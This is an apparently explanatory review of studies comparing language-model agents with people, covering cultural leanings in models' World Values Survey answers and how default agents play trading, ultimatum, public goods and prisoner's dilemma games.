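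They also compared fully analytical agents with agents that relied entirely on experience, and found that trade and affinity fluctuated more among the analytical agents. From this they derived a "stability corollary", that rational people "in the real world" can gain more but risk larger losses. This is a reasonable hypothesis about humans, but the experiment provides hardly any evidence for it, because it included no people and the agents' thinking styles came from the prompt.

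### Two other models and three students

Wang and colleagues repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with OLMo-2, a smaller model whose developers have released it openly. They describe the patterns as consistent across models:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | OLMo-2 (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange value, early to middle rounds | 3.83 to 6.00 (medians) | 6.83 to 7.40 (means) | 2.04 to 3.09 (means) |
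| Proposals accepted, scarce resource | 70% | 56.9% | 30.6% |
| Proposals accepted, abundant resource | 23% | 47.4% | 20.9% |
| Fall in exchange after a small breach | 33.3% | 5.1% | 13.9% |
| Fall in exchange after a medium breach | 65.1% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Fall in exchange after a large breach | 97% | 19.6% | 46.7% |

All the changes between the two ends of the scale go in the same direction, which is some evidence that the findings are not specific to Claude. But GPT-4o didn't become steadily less willing to accept a resource as it had more of it. Its acceptance rate rose from 56.9% to 63.9% and then 66.2% before falling to 47.4% in the most abundant category.

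The sizes of the effects also differ widely between models. After a large breach, Claude agents almost stopped trading with the offender, while GPT-4o agents reduced their trade by only a fifth. Only the model changed, while the experiment and its language stayed the same. A cultural comparison therefore needs differences that hold up across several models. Otherwise, a researcher who found a similar gap between agents with Japanese and Brazilian personas could mistake one model's behaviour for a difference in forgiveness between the two cultures.

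In the much smaller human comparison, three graduate students each took one agent's place in a game with two LLM agents. Wang and colleagues had programmed these two agents to withhold everything they promised in round 10. The students received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their resources. The researchers also ran the same game with an LLM agent in the student's place. Both the students and the agents kept trading after the betrayal, and their level of exchange eventually settled into a pattern that fluctuated but persisted.

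Wang and colleagues see "remarkable similarities" between the students and the agents, but a comparison with only three students could miss quite large differences. Refusing to trade also gives up more than half of the points available, so almost any player who wanted points would eventually go back to trading. The test covers only recovery from a betrayal. It doesn't compare people and agents on the six propositions, and it never has three humans trade with one another.

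The paper describes these participants only as graduate students, so even a perfect match would have left open which population the agents resembled.

### English and the form of exchange

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their limitations section. They write that they did not consider cultural factors, that they ran the whole study in English, and that the agents may reflect "cultural and linguistic biases embedded in their training data" rather than universal principles. This is a serious qualification, because the paper's abstract presents the theory as validated.

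Running the game in other languages would solve only part of the problem. A Chinese translation of the prompts would still contain the advice to start small and to cut off agents that break promises. It would also keep the game's assumptions about what exchange is, although societies differ on this.

Wang and colleagues' agents trade by bargaining. *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange* (2006) distinguishes between negotiated exchange, where two people agree on terms that benefit both, and reciprocal exchange, where one person does something for another without knowing whether or when the other will return the favour. Its example of reciprocal exchange is two colleagues who help each other with technical problems and career advice over time, without setting a price. The trading game lies between the two, because the agents negotiate terms but can ignore them.

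This makes it an odd test of Homans in particular. Molm (2003) points out in *Power, Trust, and Fairness* that the classical exchange theorists left bargaining out of their theories. Homans' typical example is an office worker who gives a colleague good advice and gets approval in return.

The form of exchange also affects how people feel about their partners. Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000), in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, found that reciprocal exchange produced stronger trust and commitment than negotiated exchange. One likely reason is that bargaining draws attention to the conflict between the two sides, since each can immediately see who got the better deal. In the 2006 experiment, 40 undergraduates exchanged with simulated partners under rules that put them at a disadvantage. As the researchers made reciprocal exchange more like negotiation, the participants became more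 aware of conflict and rated the exchange as less fair. They were also far more willing to keep exchanging favours with an unfair partner than to keep making agreements with one. Agents that traded favours might therefore react differently to a partner who gave too little, so the 97% fall in trade may not apply to them.

In generalized exchange, a person who gives help gets it back from someone other than the person they helped, as when the Aché share meat. *Building solidarity through generalized exchange* (Molm, Collett and Schaefer, 2007) found that this form produced the most solidarity, followed by reciprocal exchange and then negotiated exchange. Alice, Bob and Carol could in principle benefit from giving in a circle, each to the next. But every proposal in the game must state what one agent gives another and what it gets back from that same agent, so they have no direct way to suggest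 this.

The prompt for updating affinity treats an unrequested, valuable gift as a reason to like the giver more. But *Exchange and social distance* explains that the Au and Gnau are wary of the obligations that gifts create, and that the anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued such obligations can make a gift hostile. An agent representing a Gnau villager would therefore have instructions to like someone more for a gift that a real villager might well refuse.

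The relationship between the traders matters too. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins placed exchanges on a continuum. *Types of reciprocity* describes one end as generalized reciprocity, which includes sharing and pure gifts, and the other as negative reciprocity, in which people try to gain as much as they can by haggling or theft. Balanced reciprocity lies between them. Sahlins connected these forms to social distance, and people apply different moral standards to each, so driving a hard bargain might be acceptable with a stranger and shameful with a brother. Wang and colleagues' prompt describes the other agents as "unknown partners" with whom there will be no relationship after the game, so the results could apply at most to trade between strangers, and who counts as a stranger varies from place to place.

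Even the affinity scale uses commercial language. An agent that gives its partner the lowest score "demands collateral", and one that gives a middling score offers "market-standard terms". These phrases would seem natural to a business student, but the Machiguenga would probably find them a strange way to describe a relationship.

*Swift Neighbors and Persistent Strangers* (Buchan, Croson and Dawes, 2002) gives a more direct reason to doubt that one set of rules fits everyone. It reports an experiment with people in the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, who played a version of the trust game in which both players start with money. In one condition, the second player could return money to the person who had sent it. In the others, any money returned went to someone else in the sender's group or to a random participant. People cooperated less as social distance increased. The relationship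 between trusting others and returning money also differed in each of the four countries. Wang and colleagues assume a single relationship in their affinity score, in which an agent that receives what its partner promised trusts that partner more and then trades more. A redesigned simulation would need to let that relationship vary by country.

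## Whose survey answers language models resemble

Wang and colleagues suspected that their trading agents carried cultural biases from the training text. Researchers can check a model for such biases by giving it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered and seeing whose answers its own most resemble. Most use the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey that asks people about topics such as religion, family, politics and trust, usually face to face in their homes.

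### *Which Humans?*

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked one of OpenAI's early GPT models the survey's questions. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, roughly the size of a national sample, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using the 262 variables that remained after data cleaning. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany, and furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

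The paper's best-known result is a correlation of −0.70 between a nation's cultural distance from the United States and how closely GPT resembled its people. The researchers measured resemblance by correlating each nation's average answers with GPT's answers across all the variables. A nation scores high if GPT gave high answers where its people did and low answers where they did. The distances come from an existing index that covered only 49 of the 65 nations, so the correlation is based on those 49. GPT tended to resemble a nation less the further it was culturally from the United States, and this distance accounts for about half of the variance in resemblance.

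Resemblance was even more closely related to wealth. Its correlation was 0.85 with income per person (on a logarithmic scale), 0.85 with the UN's Human Development Index and 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. Rich and poor countries differ in so many ways that we can't tell from these figures whether culture, wealth or the amount of text a country puts online is responsible.

A correlation also compares only the pattern of answers. If GPT had answered two points higher than Americans on every question, its correlation with them would still have been perfect. A model can therefore be closer to Americans than to anyone else and still be unlike them. Atari and colleagues found something similar when they reduced the 262 variables to a smaller set of underlying dimensions. GPT was near the WEIRD nations on the two dimensions that captured the most variation (34% together), but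 on the next two it was an outlier from all the human populations. The paper's abstract reports this, but people who cite the paper as evidence that GPT is WEIRD tend to leave it out.

The researchers also asked GPT 1,100 times to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, which is how WEIRD people tend to describe themselves. People elsewhere more often mention their family and social roles. An agent prompted to act like an ordinary person may therefore well act like a Westerner.

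### Newer models

Newer models show a similar lean. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, 55 of the survey's questions, chosen because countries disagree most on them. Its answers correlated best with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and worst with those of Pakistan and Libya (both below 0.3). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. McIntyre (2026), in *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, reports that a Toronto AI company found leading models often match Canadian opinion better than American. "American" is therefore probably the wrong word for the lean, even in models built by American companies.

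Claude was an outlier too. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, it fell outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest country average was 9.02. Pourdavood describes such positions as ones "that no human population holds". This is true but sounds more dramatic than it is, because a country can average 10 only if everyone answers 10, so any one person who answers 10 also exceeds every country's average. Claude gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions, so the study in effect compares one very consistent respondent with the averages of whole populations.

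Combining the questions makes Claude look less extreme. Researchers often place countries on a map named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (a priority on security) to self-expression. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the survey questions behind each axis. The first axis includes questions about how important God is and whether abortion is ever justifiable. The second includes questions about happiness, petitions, homosexuality and trust in other people. Claude scored 1.88 on self-expression, higher than all 90 countries but only 0.01 above Denmark. It was about as secular as Germany.

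In June 2026, *The Economist* published a map of this kind for 25 models. According to *AI Worldviews*, a summary by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), most fell in the self-expression half but were far apart. A model's company and country were poor guides to its position, so a researcher who wants agents that resemble Chinese people can't get them by choosing a Chinese model. GPT-4o, from San Francisco, was very close to DeepSeek R1, from Hangzhou, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. A Google model and one from the Chinese company Alibaba were neighbours at the far end of self-expression, and xAI's Grok was by itself on the traditional side.

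The language of the questions may affect the answers more than the choice of model does. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 of the survey's questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model.

A model's answers can change with the language of the question without becoming more like those of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini how justifiable 13 actions were, using the wording and languages of each country's original questionnaire. The answers varied a good deal between languages, but they still matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between WEIRD and non-WEIRD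 countries than the survey responses did.

Some of this convergence comes from the method. The researchers gave each country a weighted average of the model's answers in the languages its survey used. Kenya's survey was 86% English, so Kenya's simulated answers could not differ much from Australia's, whatever the model had learned about Kenyans. Shared languages can't explain all of the convergence, though, because it varied by topic. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries. On tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging and false benefit claims, its answers condemned the behaviour almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's answers did.

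### Less WEIRD does not mean more representative

A model with a weaker Western lean may not represent everyone else better. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared the Western lean of five older models. For each model, they ranked countries by how similar their survey answers were to the model's, then compared this ranking with rankings of how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic the countries are. They measured agreement with a coefficient, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They also had three language models judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

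| Model | Agreement with "Western" | Agreement with "democratic" | Answers judged to violate human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% |

All five models leaned towards WEIRD countries, BLOOM the least. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, and that greater cultural representation brings a greater risk of discriminatory answers. The table only weakly supports these conclusions. The gap of two to four points appears only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which the researchers call the most WEIRD of the five, did about as badly as Qwen, and Llama-3 did worse than Qwen despite leaning more Western. The judges also disagreed with the researchers' classification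 in about 9% of a checked sample, which is a high error rate for measuring such small differences.

A low coefficient could also mean that the model answers badly. A model that picked options more or less at random wouldn't lean strongly towards New Zealand, but it wouldn't represent Kenya either. Some of the five models agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". This could reflect views in their training text or a weak model's tendency to agree with any statement, and the coefficients don't show which.

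### Training text or post-training?

The most obvious explanation for the lean is the training text. According to Tunguz, English makes up 46% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for training. BLOOM, which had the most multilingual training of the five models above, leaned least. This fits the explanation, although the five models differ in many other ways. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports better evidence from tests of GPT-3 before extensive fine-tuning and safety measures. The model's output could still overwrite or reverse the values in the texts it worked from, in culturally predictable ways, so post-training can't fully explain the lean.

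Post-training seems to change how varied the answers are. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, before and after successive stages of post-training. This comes closer to isolating the cause than comparing different companies' models. The models received short descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a score of 1 means the simulated people differ from each other as much as the real ones do.

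The score fell from 1.22 before post-training to 0.59 after the first stage, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points over the same stage, and a gap opened between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries. Some of the lost variation was probably noise, since the original model's predictions were more spread out than real people's answers and had a larger average error than the later versions' predictions. In a smaller Qwen model, the gap between the two groups of countries stayed small throughout.

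Ziaei then fine-tuned a post-trained version on real survey answers. It was the most accurate model in the study, at 57.9%, but it kept only 11% of the real spread of answers for Nigeria, compared with 70–87% for WEIRD countries. Simulated Nigerians would almost all have thought alike. Increasing the randomness raised the overall score only from 0.50 to 0.51. This loss of variation is a serious problem for simulations of exchange, because most of the human variation in reciprocity and trust is between people in the same country.

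Anthropic's models offer a different way to study post-training, because the company publishes the principles it uses. In its constitutional AI method, the model evaluates and revises its own responses against a written list of principles, or constitution. One early principle was to choose the "least discriminatory" response. Pourdavood argues that such principles push answers to the end of the scale, since the least discriminatory answer to a question about unwelcome neighbours is to object to none of them. Training on raters' preferences, by contrast, might move a model towards the middle of the raters' opinions. If the people who write the constitution also come from the culture that dominates the training text, the two influences could reinforce each other.

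This is plausible, and Claude did choose the most tolerant answer on all eight questions about neighbours. But Pourdavood acknowledges that the study can't separate the constitution's effect from that of the training text or other parts of post-training, because it never compares Claude with a version trained without a constitution. The study does contrast Claude with GPT in *Which Humans?*, where GPT supposedly sat among Western countries while Claude went beyond them. That contrast is shaky, because Atari and colleagues found that GPT was an outlier too. And the two models furthest towards self-expression on *The Economist*'s map came from Google and Alibaba, so extreme answers aren't unique to Anthropic's method.

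The evidence best fits an account in which the training text mostly determines which way a model's answers lean, while post-training narrows the range of answers and sometimes pushes them further. How much each contributes is still a guess. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of the same base model on constitutions from different cultures and give each copy the same survey.

### Does a survey measure anything stable?

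All of this assumes that a model has something like stable values that a questionnaire can measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, dispute this with experiments on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They test three assumptions, which they call stability, extrapolability and steerability.

Stability means that answers shouldn't depend on trivial features of the test. Researchers took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers could therefore mistake an effect of layout for a cultural difference.

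They also tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the letters. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had a very large effect on their preferences between long-term and short-term orientation (effect size 0.77) and almost none on their preferences about hierarchy (0.015). Leng and Yuan's experiments with games also ask for step-by-step reasoning, but others don't.

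Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues made the model choose between saving lives in one country and in another, it did favour some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time, for every pair of the 11 countries. They reasonably see this as a warning against reading deep biases into forced choices. But a prisoner's dilemma has no neutral option, so the leaning that appears when a model has to choose may be the more useful measurement for predicting play.

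Extrapolability means that a model that matches a culture on some issues will match it on others. The researchers grouped 65 countries using six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With one or two, their results were close to chance. This was true of both real national data and models' answers, so the problem is as much with small questionnaires as with language models. Steerability means that a prompt can make a model answer as a given nationality. Even with an optimised prompt, the models' answers were 1.94 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

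Khan and colleagues don't conclude that surveys of models are worthless, and the broad lean in models' answers holds up despite their objection. It appears in studies that used different models, questions and measures of similarity, from one that tested GPT on 262 variables to one that tested gpt-4o-mini on 13 items in dozens of languages. Changes of layout would have to push answers in the same direction in all these studies to produce the lean by accident. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to take a survey, Claude's refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but its answers to the 33 questions it answered both ways barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets. However, he didn't reverse the order of the options, which is one of the changes that affected answers in Khan and colleagues' tests.

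Finer claims are much less secure. It would be unwise to draw conclusions from whether a model is closer to Germany or New Zealand, or from its exact position on a two-axis map based on a handful of questions. One alternative to questionnaires is to study ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and placed the values expressed in Claude's responses on scales such as emotional warmth versus rigour. This avoids the artificial format of a survey, but differences between languages may partly reflect differences in what people ask for.

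### From answers to moves

None of these studies had the models play an exchange game, and very few of the answers that make models look WEIRD have an obvious connection with one. Views on abortion or the importance of God don't imply any particular way to divide ten euros. A few of the questions are more relevant. On a scale from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (individual effort should earn larger rewards), Claude answered 2, while the lowest country average was 4.37. This is only weak evidence that Claude would split the money evenly in a dictator game, because a survey answer doesn't affect a payoff. A choice in the game does, and it may also depend on what the experimenter has told the agent about its goals.

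Even in people, survey answers about values do not consistently predict behaviour. Atari and colleagues cite research in which World Values Survey answers strongly predicted prosocial behaviour, whereas Oosterbeek and colleagues found that a country's level of trust had no effect on ultimatum game offers. Falk and colleagues dealt with this by choosing survey questions that had already predicted how people behaved in paid experiments. Researchers would have to repeat that check on models before using the same questions to predict how agents play.

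In Herrmann and colleagues' data, antisocial punishment was more common where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, so questions about these would be a good place to start testing whether models play as they answer. GPT-4o-mini condemned all three in nearly every language. If its play followed its answers, its agents would rarely punish high contributors in Greek or Arabic, although students in Athens and Muscat often did. Claude's answers were close to Denmark's on self-expression. If that similarity carried over into a public goods game, Claude agents would contribute about as much as the students in Copenhagen, both with and without punishment.

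## How agents cooperate when no culture is specified

In most experiments, default agents, whose prompts name no culture, don't play exchange games like Westerners, even though language models' survey answers lean towards Western countries. Default agents often open a game roughly as Western students do, but they soon diverge, and different models diverge in opposite directions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) counts fifteen studies that compare agents with people in strategic games and reports a divergence in every one, although at least two of the studies in its table had no human participants.

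### Twelve models and the human averages

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve models play a set of games and compared the results with published human averages. All twelve are small open-weight models, so the results don't show how the largest commercial models play.

Bin Tareaf decided in advance how close a model had to be to human behaviour. People offer 40% on average in the ultimatum game, and a model matched them only if the 90% confidence interval for its average offer lay entirely between 35% and 45%. This is a better test than looking for a statistically significant difference, because a study with few runs can easily miss a difference that exists.

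Only one of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-14B, matched the human average in the ultimatum game. None matched the human average of 28% in the dictator game, where the same margin applied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no model fell within the 20% to 50% range of average cooperation found in human studies.

The public goods game used the standard design of four players, 20 tokens and ten rounds. People contribute about half their tokens in the first round, and eight of the eleven models with enough data came within ten percentage points of that. But people's contributions usually fall to about 15% by the last round, and no model came within ten points of that. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change, and one contributed less.

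| | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50% | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7% | 50% | 89% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% | 49% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% | 50% | 99% | 22% |

(The Qwen models come from Alibaba and Gemma from Google. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

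Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but gave everything to the common pot, while Qwen3-32B did almost the reverse, so calling either model cooperative or uncooperative would be misleading. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose contributions declined as people's do, but they started far lower than people's.

### Similar openings

A model can match the human average in the first round without its agents contributing as people do. Two of the eight matching models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B, averaged 50% with no variation between runs, probably because every agent put in 10 of its 20 tokens. Half is an easy number to choose without thinking about the game. A human group reaches a similar average with some people giving everything and others giving nothing.

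That mixture is also part of the usual explanation for why human contributions fall. Many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others do and cut their contributions once they see free riders. Bin Tareaf ran a simple program that follows this rule, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, with students in St Gallen, one of the cities in Herrmann and colleagues' study. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute, it gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token they gave, which is typical of human conditional cooperators. In actual play, however, the students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the agents' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Teo concludes that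 the agents don't revise their expectations as the game goes on. Another reason may be that four copies of one model are unlikely to include a free rider for the others to react to.

Older models showed the same contrast between opening moves and later play. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, ran trust games on ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. In a single game, default agents sent amounts similar to those people sent. The agents differed more from people in how much they returned and in how they played over several rounds. The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment about testosterone, so they don't represent people, or even Westerners, in general.

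People also cooperate more when they will keep meeting the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses human data in which cooperation was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. It tests five small models under both conditions. Qwen 2.5 cooperated every time in both, and Microsoft's Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). The study is small, and its prompt told each agent that it was a human with limited ability to compute strategies. Still, if direct reciprocity explained the agents' cooperation, they should have cooperated less when partners changed, and they mostly didn't.

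### Could they resemble some other society?

Bin Tareaf acknowledges that the human averages are overwhelmingly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. A model that doesn't match them might still play like people somewhere else. Average ultimatum offers in the fifteen small-scale societies ranged from about 25% to 57%, so a researcher could match many of the models to one of them. Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B offered slightly less than the Quichua and the Machiguenga, and Qwen2.5-7B offered slightly more than the whale hunters of Lamalera.

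The agents resemble these human groups less when they respond to offers. Bin Tareaf gave each model a fixed set of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Gemma2-9B refused nearly all of them, whereas the Machiguenga refused almost nothing. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, which is closer to what the Machiguenga did, but probably not for the same reason. In another version of the game, a responder who refused received 40 points, and Qwen3-8B still accepted offers of 10. A Machiguenga farmer who accepts a small offer because it is better than nothing would presumably take the 40.

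In that version, Qwen3-32B refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned it more. People in the ordinary game commonly start refusing when offers fall to around a third of the money, so the model may have been repeating a result from its training text instead of working out what the new rules rewarded. An agent that repeated results from Western students would appear to have a Western sense of fairness, but it might not show it in a game that nobody had written about.

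A model can also match people because of how the experimenter formats the prompt. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, but when Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, its cooperation fell by 58 percentage points to about 27%, which is within the human range. Only 8 of 71 comparisons involving this kind of change showed a significant shift, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the prompt's content. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points, so a default agent's behaviour depends on choices that many researchers would regard as neutral.

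Two of the studies tested the same models in nearly the same public goods game, but the larger model contributed more in one and less in the other. In Bin Tareaf's version, Qwen2.5-7B ended with contributions of 48% and the 14B model with 79%. In Teo's, the 7B model contributed 78% in the last round and the 14B model 62%. The studies differed in wording, memory and technical settings, so we can't tell which difference reversed the order.

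### Differences between companies and generations

Commercial models vary just as much. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper gives a human average of about 37%, but this is only a rough guide to how people would compare, because it comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while the agents' rates pool ten different games, most of which lasted ten rounds.

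Cooperation rates sometimes differed widely between successive models from the same company. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A human culture is unlikely to change that much in two years, but a researcher who repeated a simulation with a newer model could mistake the change for a finding about people.

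Affonso reports that the company that made a model predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does, and suggests that companies' post-training is responsible. This fits Anthropic's larger models, which all cooperated in 69–72% of cases, but its smaller Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, so knowing that OpenAI made a model helps very little in predicting how often it cooperates.

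Teo provides more direct evidence about post-training by comparing versions of the same models before and after the company trained them to follow instructions. The trained versions contributed more in the first round, and this training had a larger effect than any other setting Teo varied. A default agent's initial generosity may therefore be due in good part to its training as a helpful assistant, whatever society its training text came from.

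The models also differed in how they treated a partner who had just cooperated or defected:

| | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Cooperated after partner defected | Cooperated in the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude's play is close to tit-for-tat, and Gemini's is similar until the last round, when it always defects. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round, so neither model ends the game as people do. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B reversed the usual pattern and cooperated slightly more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

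Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, because it often cooperates in the final round, when its partner can no longer retaliate. But the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed programs such as "always cooperate" and "always defect", with one trial for each combination. Since Claude almost always copied its partner's last move, its 57% cooperation rate in the final round may largely reflect how many of those programs were still cooperating. The contrast with Gemini is more secure, because Gemini faced the same kinds of programs. The finding that GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, even with partners that had just done so, is also more secure.

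### Punishment without a culture

The option to punish free riders usually raises human contributions, though in Athens and Muscat it did nothing of the kind. Teo gave the Qwen 2.5 agents the same option. By the last round, it had raised people's contributions by about twelve tokens in the experiments Teo uses for comparison, while the agents' contributions fell at every size:

| | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
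|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | +0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | +0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that agents who contributed more also received more punishment. Three of these models therefore seem to show the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found among students in some cities. Punishment also seems not to increase contributions in these models, as is usual when it is antisocial. Someone who knew the human data might conclude that the agents had picked up the norms of a city like Athens.

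The rest of Teo's data makes this unlikely. The 32B model, which belongs to the same family as the others, instead punished low contributors more. A cultural norm seems unlikely to reverse with model size. The pattern also changed substantially when Teo called the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" without changing its cost or effect.

The likely human motive, revenge, was missing too. Among the agents, punishment received in one round had almost no correlation with punishment given in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12). The 1.5B and 14B models punished high contributors in the very first round, before anyone had anything to avenge. (The 7B model started by punishing low contributors and switched later, so it doesn't fit this account as neatly.)

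The format of the prompt might offer a simpler explanation. The prompt lists each member's contribution and asks for a number from 0 to 10 beside each member's letter, and a weak model might just write larger numbers for larger contributions. Nobody has tested this, but an experimenter could list how much each member kept instead of how much they gave. Teo also warns that the program recorded zero punishment when it couldn't read a reply, so the agents probably punished more than the data show.

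Bin Tareaf found a similar failure in a wider set of models. In four of the nine models with enough data, the option to punish significantly lowered contributions in the last round, by as much as 53% of the tokens available. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

Even when agents contribute as much as people do, they may enforce cooperation differently. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed an average of 18.71 tokens, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier study. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A researcher who looked only at contributions would think the agents had reproduced the human result. If the same agents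 could only punish, as in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, they would lose the ability to reward, which they used more often.

### The Donor Game

A small bias in agents' default behaviour can grow over the many encounters, and sometimes several generations, of a simulated society. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) shows how this can happen with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

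Their Donor Game tests indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round, the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. The agents alternate between giving and receiving, and they don't know how many rounds there will be.

Each agent has only 11 possible partners for 12 rounds, so it must meet at least one of them twice. Vallinder and Hughes say that this never happens, which would rule out direct reciprocity. The repeat meetings probably make little difference, since the prompt doesn't include the donor's own history with the recipient.

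The donor sees a short record of what share the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what share the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on, up to three steps back. The extra steps matter because an agent that gave nothing might be selfish, or might have been refusing to help someone selfish. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to one step, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and the small gains among Gemini agents disappeared. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a similar game in which agents learn about reputations from public gossip.

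After the last round, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and join the next game. This continues for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes call the process cultural evolution because agents learn strategies from earlier agents, but it doesn't involve any particular human culture.

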